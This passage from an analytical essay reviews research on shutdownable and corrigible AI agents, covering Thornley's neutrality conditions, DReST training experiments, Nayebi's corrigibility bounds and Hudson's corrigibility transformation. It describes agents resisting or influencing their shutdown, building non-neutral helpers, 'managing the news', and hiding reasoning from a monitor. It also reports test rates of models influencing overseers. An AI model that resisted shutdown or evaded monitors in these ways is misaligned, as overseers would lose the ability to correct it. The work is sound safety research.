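An agent that is only roughly neutral may not meet the condition against costly shifts. If it picks the longer trajectory 98% of the time, the definition still counts it as having no preference. But if the other 2% of its choices are errors, the longer trajectory is worth 3.9τ more to it, and it would gain by sacrificing up to 3.1τ to make that trajectory 80 percentage points more likely. Thornley and colleagues reply that someone who chooses by tossing a biased coin, then accepts a loss to bias it further, is still defeating their own purpose, since they could have chosen directly. This reply is right if the agent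 randomises on purpose, but not if its randomness is error. Designers therefore have a reason to aim for even splits, although the definition doesn't require them.

An exactly neutral agent won't resist shutdown if resisting would leave it even slightly worse off, but a noisy agent resists up to 1% of the time even when resisting leaves it worse off by 4.6τ. Thornley's claim that resistance always uses up *some* resources is plausible, but a noisy agent's resistance is rare only if the loss is large compared with its noise.

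Approximation weakens Maximality most. If a logit agent allows shutdown 99% of the time when its only alternative is any one of 1,000 ways of resisting, it will resist 91% of the time when all 1,000 are available at once.

### A slight interest in staying on

An agent could also care a little about the odds of shutdown. Suppose it gives a weight k to true expected utility and 1 − k to the neutral calculation, with both lengths counting equally. If resisting costs c at either length, and the shift in probability would raise expected utility by G before that cost, the agent resists only when

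k × G > c

In the paperclip example, resisting adds 80 percentage points to the chance of two more paperclips, so G is 1.6. If resisting means giving up one paperclip (c = 1), the agent allows shutdown unless k exceeds 62.5%. If it means giving up only 0.01 paperclips, a k of 0.7% is enough to make the agent resist. Any positive k violates POST, so the theorem no longer applies, but the agent still allows shutdown as long as k is below c/G.

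Exact neutrality also has a drawback that a small k would remove. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 legally or steal $2. Stealing raises the chance of early shutdown, which would forfeit a later $100, from 1% to 99%. The neutral agent steals because stealing pays a dollar more whether or not it is shut down early, even though this lowers the user's expected earnings from $100 to $3. With k just above 1%, it would earn the $1 legally instead. Thornley replies that a reckless agent still lets its operators shut it down and retrain it, for instance to dislike theft. The recklessness therefore seems acceptable when the operators can undo the harm.

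### How DReST rewards randomness

Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to produce agents that settle on one best action. To train an agent to choose lengths at random, Thornley and colleagues use a scheme called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent plays a series of rounds in the same environment and can't tell which round it is in. In round i, collecting a coin of value c earns

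λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, k is here the number of available lengths, and m is the most it could collect at its chosen length.

Take λ = 0.9 and two lengths. If the agent chose the short one in three of the first ten rounds and the long one in seven, the multipliers for round 11 are:

- short: 0.9^(3 − 5) = 1.23;
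- long: 0.9^(7 − 5) = 0.81.

An agent with a memory would pick the short length. Thornley and colleagues prove that, for an agent without a memory, every optimal policy chooses between the two lengths with equal probability every time, then collects as much as it can at the chosen length.

The incentive is weak near an even split. In a series of two rounds, the second multiplier is 0.949 if the agent repeats a length and 1.054 if it switches. It averages 1.001 for an agent that splits 50/50 and 0.999 for one that splits 60/40. The penalty for repetition is larger in longer series. An agent that chose the same length in all 32 rounds of a series would have a final multiplier of 0.20.

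Designers don't need to know m exactly. In one experiment, Thornley and colleagues left m out and made one length up to ten times as rewarding as the other. The trained agents still scored above 0.5 on the researchers' measure of neutrality, which means they chose each length at least 11% of the time.

### How neutral did the trained agents become?

The measure of neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length. With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent picks each equally often and 0 if it always picks the same one. *Usefulness* is the share of the available reward that the agent collects, given the length it chose.

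Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, to collect coins in small grid worlds. Each world had a button that delayed shutdown. They also fine-tuned a language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the same choice. A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* used two larger models and everyday tasks, such as writing a policy memo with or without extra running time. These are the scores on unfamiliar test cases:

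| Agent | Training | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| PPO | DReST | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C | Ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| A2C | DReST | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ordinary reward | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | DReST | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | Before DReST | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | After DReST | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Before DReST | 0.71 | 0.94 |
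| Llama-3.1-8B | After DReST | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In 1,000 test prompts, the DReST version of Llama-3.2-3B always chose the best trajectory of a given length, a long one 436 times and a short one 564 times. In the grid worlds, DReST made the agents more useful than ordinary training did. Cullen and colleagues attribute this to randomness preventing the agents from overfitting to the training worlds.

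POST applies to every pair of lengths, but these scores are averages. PPO's 0.75 could mean a 21/79 split in every world, or a 50/50 split in three quarters of the worlds and a fixed choice in the rest. In the worlds with a fixed choice, the agent would have the preference that POST forbids.

### Would they pay to influence their shutdown?

Random choice between lengths is only the premise. What matters for safety is whether the agent refuses to pay for a later shutdown. Cullen and colleagues tested this with 100 prompts in which a model could influence the human overseer who would decide when to shut it down. In their example, the options are:

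| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the overseer alone | 21 coins (90% chance) | 46 coins (10%) | 23.5 |
| Influence the overseer | 8 coins (25%) | 30 coins (75%) | 24.5 |

Models with ordinary training influenced the overseer on 91% of prompts, and DReST models did so on 47%. A fully neutral agent would never do so, because it would lose at least 13 coins whether the run is short or long.

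A result of 47 in 100 is what we would expect from a coin toss. The DReST model may have treated the two answers as a short and a long trajectory and picked one at random, as it was trained to do. That would still violate Neutrality, but it would suggest that the model had wrongly applied random choice to lotteries. A more capable model might tell lotteries and trajectories apart. Alternatively, the model may have weighed the costs and been only partly deterred. The test can't distinguish these explanations. The 91% figure is also hard to interpret, since the prompt described influencing the overseer as the way to "maximise expected value".

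The later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* is more informative. It used 500 prompts about ordinary tasks and read the probability of each answer directly from the model. In one prompt, a speech would score 4 after an early shutdown or 9 after a late one. The model could raise the chance of a late shutdown from 40% to 70% by giving up one point whether shutdown came early or late.

| | Average probability of influencing shutdown | Prompts where influencing was the likelier answer |
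|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before DReST | 62% | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B after DReST | 30% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B before DReST | 42% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after DReST | 23% | 0% |

Qwen went well past 50%, and Llama started below 50% and fell further. A general increase in randomness would instead have moved both models towards 50%.

Control prompts support this reading for Qwen. It favoured influencing shutdown when that raised its score at every length, was nearly indifferent when influence didn't affect its score, and leaned against it when influence lowered its score. Llama tended to avoid influencing shutdown even when doing so would have left its score unchanged or raised it at every length. It seems to have learned partly to avoid influencing shutdown regardless of the effect on its score, which is a fairly safe departure from neutrality.

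Even so, 30% is a long way from never. The two columns of the table differ so much because the model usually leans only mildly towards the right answer. Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes likely answers more likely, would help, but it would also make the choice between lengths less even. If the model picks its answer in a single draw, the effect is:

| Temperature | An answer with a 30% chance | An answer with a 49% chance |
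|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 48% |
| 0.1 | 0.02% | 40% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

At a temperature of 0.1, a model that started with a 49/51 split between lengths would still choose randomly, and it would almost never give anything up to influence its shutdown. At a temperature of zero, it would always choose the same length, which violates POST. A well-balanced model therefore has a useful range of temperatures, which shrinks as its split becomes less even.

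The prompts also set a fairly large penalty for influence. With a penalty of one point and a G of 1.5, as in the speech example, an agent could give up to two thirds of its weight to true expected score and still decline. The theory's strongest prediction is that a tiny penalty is enough, and the evidence on that is discouraging. If Qwen is indifferent when there is no penalty, and a one-point penalty lowers its rate of choosing influence to 30%, the logit model implies that the penalty would have to exceed five points out of ten to bring that rate below 1%.

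Nobody in this group has yet tested Neutrality+ systematically. Cullen and colleagues left it to future work, and the later version tests only Neutrality. A test would need choices like the investment example, in which each option is better at a different length. The tester would check whether the model's answer stays the same when its own action changes the odds of shutdown.

### Sub-agents and other loopholes

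An agent that doesn't resist shutdown might build other agents that do. Thornley replies that the easiest way for an AI to make helpers is to copy itself, and the copies would be neutral too. Making a helper that isn't neutral would probably require a new training process, which is difficult and could be monitored by humans. The reply is weaker if the agent can use another company's model, since it could then get a helper that isn't neutral without training one.

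A neutral agent can even have a reason to build such a helper. Suppose an agent has earned $2 and will soon learn whether its prospects are good or bad, each with a 50% chance. If they are bad, it will keep running but earn nothing more. If they are good, it could earn another $3, but there is an 80% chance that its operators will shut it down first. Before it learns which, it can build a robot that will lower this chance to 20%. No trajectory pays more than before, but a larger share of the long ones now pay $5, so the average payoff given a late shutdown rises from $2.50 to $3.33. A neutral agent will therefore prefer to build the robot if it is free. This is called *managing the news*, and it happens even when every premise of the theorem holds exactly.

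A Neutrality+ agent would decline a commitment that costs more than 42 cents at each length. Thornley expects such commitments to be costly in practice. He adds that a neutral agent won't pay extra to hide what it is doing, so its operators can usually notice and shut it down.

A Neutrality+ agent may also resist shutdown if surviving the attempt would be evidence that it is powerful. Suppose the paperclip agent expects to make ten paperclips, not two, if it resists and is still running afterwards. Resisting then scores 0 + 10 and allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3, so the agent resists. Thornley answers that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting. In his example, this feeble resistance raises the chance of a late shutdown from 10% to only 10.01%.

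### Will neutrality carry over from training?

Thornley designed POST as a safeguard for agents whose other goals turn out wrong. If training can fail to instil the right goals, it might fail to instil POST for the same reasons. He replies that POST is much simpler than human values, and that developers can easily observe a trajectory's length, so they are unlikely to reward the wrong thing. Cullen and colleagues plan to compare how well POST and alternative conditions generalise.

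The grid-world experiments already show that simplicity isn't enough to make neutrality generalize without varied training. PPO agents trained on only 34 worlds averaged 0.85 for neutrality in those worlds but 0.52 in unfamiliar ones. Adding rotated, reflected and shifted copies, for a total of 976 training worlds, brought the average to about 0.80 in both. Going from written multiple-choice questions to an agent that could really disable its off switch is a much larger change than going from one grid world to another.

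## Can built-in safety margins absorb learning error?

Thornley's theorem makes no allowance for error, so predicting what a roughly neutral agent will do takes separate calculations. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves a result about shutdown that does allow for error. It gives an upper bound on how often an agent will misbehave when it learns its objectives and plans its actions imperfectly. The bound is useful for a single decision if the errors are small in every possible situation. It is too loose to be useful for a series of decisions, but a different calculation gives a tighter one.

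### Five objectives

A *corrigible* agent accepts correction. Nate Soares and colleagues set out five criteria in 2015: the agent shuts down when asked, doesn't prevent people from asking, doesn't cause them to ask, makes sure any agents it creates are corrigible too, and otherwise pursues its normal goal.

Nayebi uses the version of the off-switch game in which the human and the assistant each see only part of the situation. The assistant can act without approval, wait for approval or switch itself off, and it can also send messages. It maximises a weighted sum of five scores:

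| Objective | Score | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off | 10 |
| Switch access | 0 if the off switch stays as usable as it would have been, down to −1 if not | 6 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | 5 |
| Low impact | 0 if the assistant changes no more than doing nothing would, down to −1 | 4 |
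| Task | The human's utility, between −B and B | 1 |

The low-impact score uses a list of other things someone might care about, such as keeping the power on, and measures how much the assistant's behaviour changes them on average.

In the basic off-switch game, a robot waits for the human's decision only if the human's decisions are informative enough. Nayebi's assistant is rewarded for the act of waiting, so it waits however often the human errs, even if it is driving a car and the human is a toddler.

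Nayebi calls the weighted sum lexicographic, because the gaps between the weights stop the task reward from outweighing a violation. With B = 1, a lie costs the assistant 10 points, since the truthfulness score falls from +1 to −1. At most, it could gain 4 points on low impact and 2 on the task. Lying therefore leaves it at least 4 points worse off, and this is the margin for truthfulness. In general, the three margins are

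- Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅, for waiting;
- Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅, for telling the truth;
- Δ₃ = |c_min|α₄ − 2Bα₅, for avoiding impact.

Here α₁ to α₅ are the weights and c_min is the low-impact score for the smallest impact that counts. If c_min is −1, the example weights give margins of 4, 4 and 2. Switch access needs no separate margin, because waiting already leaves the switch alone.

### One decision

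The one-step theorem allows two kinds of error. The *model error*, ε_model, is the largest difference between the learned weighted sum and the true one in any possible history. The *control error*, ε_ctrl, is how far the assistant's plan falls short of the best plan. The probability that the assistant fails to wait, lies or has an impact is then at most

C × (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model), where C = 1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃

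Suppose the assistant lies with probability P. Replacing its lies with true statements would gain it at least Δ₂ × P. If its total error is ε, it can gain at most ε, so P is at most ε/Δ₂. The same argument limits the probabilities of the other two failures, and adding the three limits gives the theorem. With the example weights, C = 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/2 = 1, so a total error of 0.01 allows at most a 1% chance of failure.

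Nayebi measures the control error against the true objective, which would make the model error redundant. It is easier for designers to measure the control error against the learned objective. If they do, the 2δ argument for close utility functions gives a total of ε_ctrl + 2ε_model, so the theorem's formula still holds, with some slack.

The guarantee requires accurate learning. If planning is perfect and each of the five scores is off by at most η, the weighted sum can be off by as much as 26η. To keep failures below 1%, η must be below about 0.0001. Multiplying all the weights by ten would not help, because the errors in the weighted sum would grow as fast as the margins.

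Small impacts can also eliminate the margin. If the smallest impact has a score of −0.1, it subtracts only 0.4 points, less than the 2 points the task could add. Cutting the task's weight to 0.1 restores a positive margin of 0.2 but raises C to about 5.3. Nayebi suggests rounding every impact up to a whole step, so that even the slightest one carries a substantial penalty. But rounding makes the score very sensitive to error. If the true impact is zero and the assistant estimates it at a millionth, the rounded score is wrong by a full step. Four times that error exceeds the margin, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything.

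A corrigible assistant can still do harm if the human approves bad actions, so the one-step theorem has a second part. It assumes that the human shuts the assistant down whenever the action has lower expected utility than shutdown, and that shutdown is not harmful on average. If the task is worth g on average when the assistant doesn't fail, the human benefits overall as long as the total error is at most g/((B + g)C). With B = 1, C = 1 and g = 0.5, this limit is one third. At that level of error the assistant could fail a third of the time, so guaranteeing benefit on average is much weaker than guaranteeing corrigibility.

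### Average error or worst-case error?

The paper's abstract describes each objective as learned to a "mean-squared error ε", but the theorems require a bound on the error in every possible history. Training directly reduces only the average error, as it does with reward models.

For example, suppose the learned truthfulness score is perfect except in one history in a million, where it rates a lie as true and throws the weighted sum off by 10. The mean-squared error is only 0.0001, but the worst-case error is 10, so the theorem's limit on the probability of failure becomes 40, or 4,000%. Training could easily miss such a rare error, but an assistant that gains from the lie has a reason to seek out the situation that allows it.

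Truthfulness has only two possible scores, so any wrong verdict is an error this large. The theorem therefore requires a lie detector that is right about every message the assistant could send. If every history had at least a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in training, a low enough mean-squared error would guarantee that accuracy. But the error would have to be below about 6 × 10⁻¹² to keep failures below 1%.

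As with the 2δ bound, an average error is enough if it covers the histories that the trained assistant produces and those it would produce if someone corrected its failures. The square root of the mean-squared error in those histories would support the abstract's claim. To measure that error, someone would have to examine what the trained assistant does and determine the true scores. Anyone who could do that could also count the failures directly, and 300 randomly chosen runs without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

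### Many decisions

The multi-step theorem covers T rounds, each counting γ times as much as the one before. It also requires any agents that the assistant creates to inherit its objectives. The probability of at least one failure is at most the product of three terms:

- the total error, ε_ctrl + 4ε_model/(1 − γ);
- the sum of 1/(Δⱼ − ε₀) over the three margins;
- a growth factor, 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1).

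The new quantity ε₀ allows for the effects of a correction on later rounds. If the assistant waits now instead of acting, everything that follows may be different. The proof assumes the worst, which is that every later round goes from the highest possible reward to the lowest. This gives

ε₀ = 2B_max × γ/(1 − γ), where B_max = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅

Every margin must exceed ε₀, which is possible only if the assistant is extremely short-sighted. The third margin is less than α₄, and B_max is more than 4α₄ because the first three weights each exceed the fourth. So α₄ must exceed 8α₄γ/(1 − γ), and γ must therefore be below 1/9. The other two margins lower this limit to 1/11, which designers could approach by setting the first four weights close to the ratio 2:1:1:1 and making the task's weight tiny. With the example weights, B_max is 26 and γ must be below 1/27.

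Even at a discount factor of γ = 1/11, a reward two rounds away counts for less than 1% of an immediate reward. Agents trained for long tasks often use discount factors of 0.99 or higher.

The appendix to the first version of the paper gives a limit of 1/3 when c_min is −1. But Nayebi reaches that figure by increasing α₄ without counting the increases this forces in the three weights above it. For larger discount factors, the appendix recommends clipping rewards to a narrower range. That can't work once γ reaches 1/2. If clipping keeps each round's reward between −K and K, no margin can exceed 2K, but ε₀ is 2Kγ/(1 − γ), which is at least 2K when γ ≥ 1/2.

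The growth factor creates the opposite problem:

| Discount factor γ | Can the margins exceed ε₀? | Growth factor for five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Yes | 168,421 |
| 0.1 | No | 11,111 |
| 0.9 | No | 6.2 |
| 0.99 | No | 5.1 |

At γ = 0.1, no choice of weights satisfies the theorem's conditions. Even if one did, and the second term were only 1, the growth factor would turn a total error of 0.01 into a limit of more than 100. At γ = 0.05, weights of 21, 11, 10.5, 10 and 0.1 satisfy the conditions, giving margins of 10.8, 10.8 and 9.8 and an ε₀ of about 5.5. The limit on the probability of failure over five rounds is then about 103,500 times the total error, so keeping it below 1% requires a total error of at most about one ten-millionth.

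This growth reflects how little later rounds count, not just a weakness of the proof. At γ = 0.05, the fifth round counts 1/160,000 as much as the first, so an assistant could misbehave in it and still have an almost perfect plan by its own standard. In the essay *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi describes the failure probability as growing linearly rather than exponentially. This is true as the errors get larger, but the upper limit on that probability grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

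The theorem has two further parts, both weak. One concerns a "control meter" that runs from 0 (full human control) to 1 (no human control). If the assistant doesn't fail, the probability that the meter ever exceeds a level λ in T rounds is at most e^(−λ²/(2T)). For λ = 0.5, this upper bound is 97.5% over five rounds and 99.9% over 100.

The other part guarantees that the human benefits compared with immediate shutdown, but only if g is at least B. Since no task is worth more than B, g must equal B, and the formula then tolerates no error. This follows from assuming that shutdown might be worth as much as B in every round. If shutdown is worth zero instead, the same argument tolerates any failure probability up to g/(B + g), as in the one-step case.

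### A longer horizon

One commenter on Nayebi's essay doubted that ranked objectives can work for an agent that maximises expected value, because such an agent is rarely certain how its actions will affect its first objective and so might spend all its effort on that one. Nayebi replied that the four safety objectives are tests of a single step, and that only the task involves long-term planning. The commenter agreed that this described the mathematics, but thought it would be hard to build an AI that is short-sighted about only those four objectives.

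The points for passing the tests still add up over time. With the example weights, a truthful assistant that waits earns 15 safety points per round. If those points stop when someone switches it off, it loses future rounds worth 135 points at γ = 0.9, whereas it loses at most 32 points, once, by acting without approval. If the assistant expects the human to shut it down over its present plan but approve its later ones, it has a reason to bypass her, and the reward for deference would make it resist shutdown. The multi-step theorem rules this out only because its discount factor is so small.

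Designers could remove this incentive by giving safe behaviour a score of 0 and violations a negative score, so that the assistant loses no safety points by being off. This changes nothing in a single round. It also makes a better bound possible. Instead of correcting one failure and assuming the worst about later rounds, we can compare the assistant with one that acts identically until the first failure and safely from then on. The failure costs at least |c_min|α₄, and the task can make up at most 2Bα₅ per round. Therefore

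P(failure within T rounds) ≤ γ^(−(T−1)) × total error / (|c_min|α₄ − 2Bα₅/(1 − γ))

This assumes that a safe option is always available, as Nayebi's one-step proof does. The denominator can be positive at any discount factor below 1 if the task's weight is small enough.

Suppose γ = 0.99, α₄ = 10, α₅ = 0.025, and, as before, B = 1 and c_min = −1. Over 100 rounds, the limit on failures is about 0.54 times the total error, so a total error of 0.018 keeps failures below 1%. That is far more than the one ten-millionth that Nayebi's theorem allowed for five rounds. If planning is perfect, the model error can be up to 0.00005 in each round.

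Several difficulties remain:

- The model error must still be small in every history, or at least on average in the histories that matter.
- The bound is useful only for a number of rounds not much larger than 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, the first factor is 2.7 for 100 rounds but about 23,000 for 1,000. Using γ = 0.999 instead would cover 1,000 rounds, but both the task's weight and the model error would have to be ten times smaller.
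- The task has very little influence. In the example, the difference between the best and worst possible task results is 0.05 points, the same as an error of 0.5% in the low-impact score. An assistant with slightly inaccurate safety scores could therefore be safe but nearly useless.

### Putting it into practice

The first version of the paper, from July 2025, called the design the "first implementable framework" for corrigibility. It proposed measuring deference by how likely a language model is to produce a stop signal, truthfulness by fact-checking the model's answers, and task performance by an ordinary reward model. These measurements could help with training, but they don't provide the worst-case limits that the theorems need. The November 2025 revision instead claimed the "first complete formal solution", and the published version of February 2026 warns that the results are not a "turn-key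 solution for current LLMs". No one seems to have published an implementation of all five objectives. In a January 2026 workshop talk, Nayebi argued that the probability of failure can now be quantified, and that whether it is acceptable depends on how the system is used.

Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can decide in every case whether an agent modified by attackers will ever violate corrigibility. One could build an agent that misbehaves as soon as a certain program finishes running, and no general method can determine whether a program will finish. Nayebi therefore recommends repeated checks over a limited number of steps. However, the checker in the first version's proof passes any agent whose estimated violation rate is below one quarter, so an agent that misbehaved in 1% of runs would almost always pass.

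Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, avoids the problem of later rounds by setting the discount factor to zero. The agent first predicts how well each action would serve its original goal if it could refuse shutdown at no cost. It then receives that prediction as an immediate reward, whether or not it refuses, plus a small bonus for accepting. Hudson's example is an agent that crosses a grid towards a target and may receive a shutdown request on the way. It can also take a detour to a button that blocks such requests. If the direct route is worth 10, the detour costs 1 and the bonus is 0.5, the rewards are:

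| | Refuse shutdown | Accept shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly | 10 | 10.5 |
| Press the button first | 9 | 9.5 |

The agent goes directly and accepts shutdown. It can still pursue long-term goals, because the predictions take the future into account.

Prediction errors don't affect the choice between accepting and refusing shutdown, since both rewards use the same prediction. But they can affect the choice of route. In this example, errors of more than 0.5 could make the agent press the button. If the agent lost only 0.01 by pressing it, errors of 0.005 would be enough. Hudson notes that the agent must lose at least a small amount by interfering with the shutdown system, and once predictions are imperfect, that loss has to be more than twice the largest error. The agent must also learn to choose the action with the highest reward, and if its own estimates of the rewards are off by more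 than half the bonus, it may refuse shutdown.

Hudson tested the method in grid worlds. Agents trained the ordinary way avoided shutdown, while those trained on the transformed goal accepted it. When Hudson described the transformed goal to language models in a prompt, the models became much less likely to disguise their reasoning from a monitor that could have them shut down.
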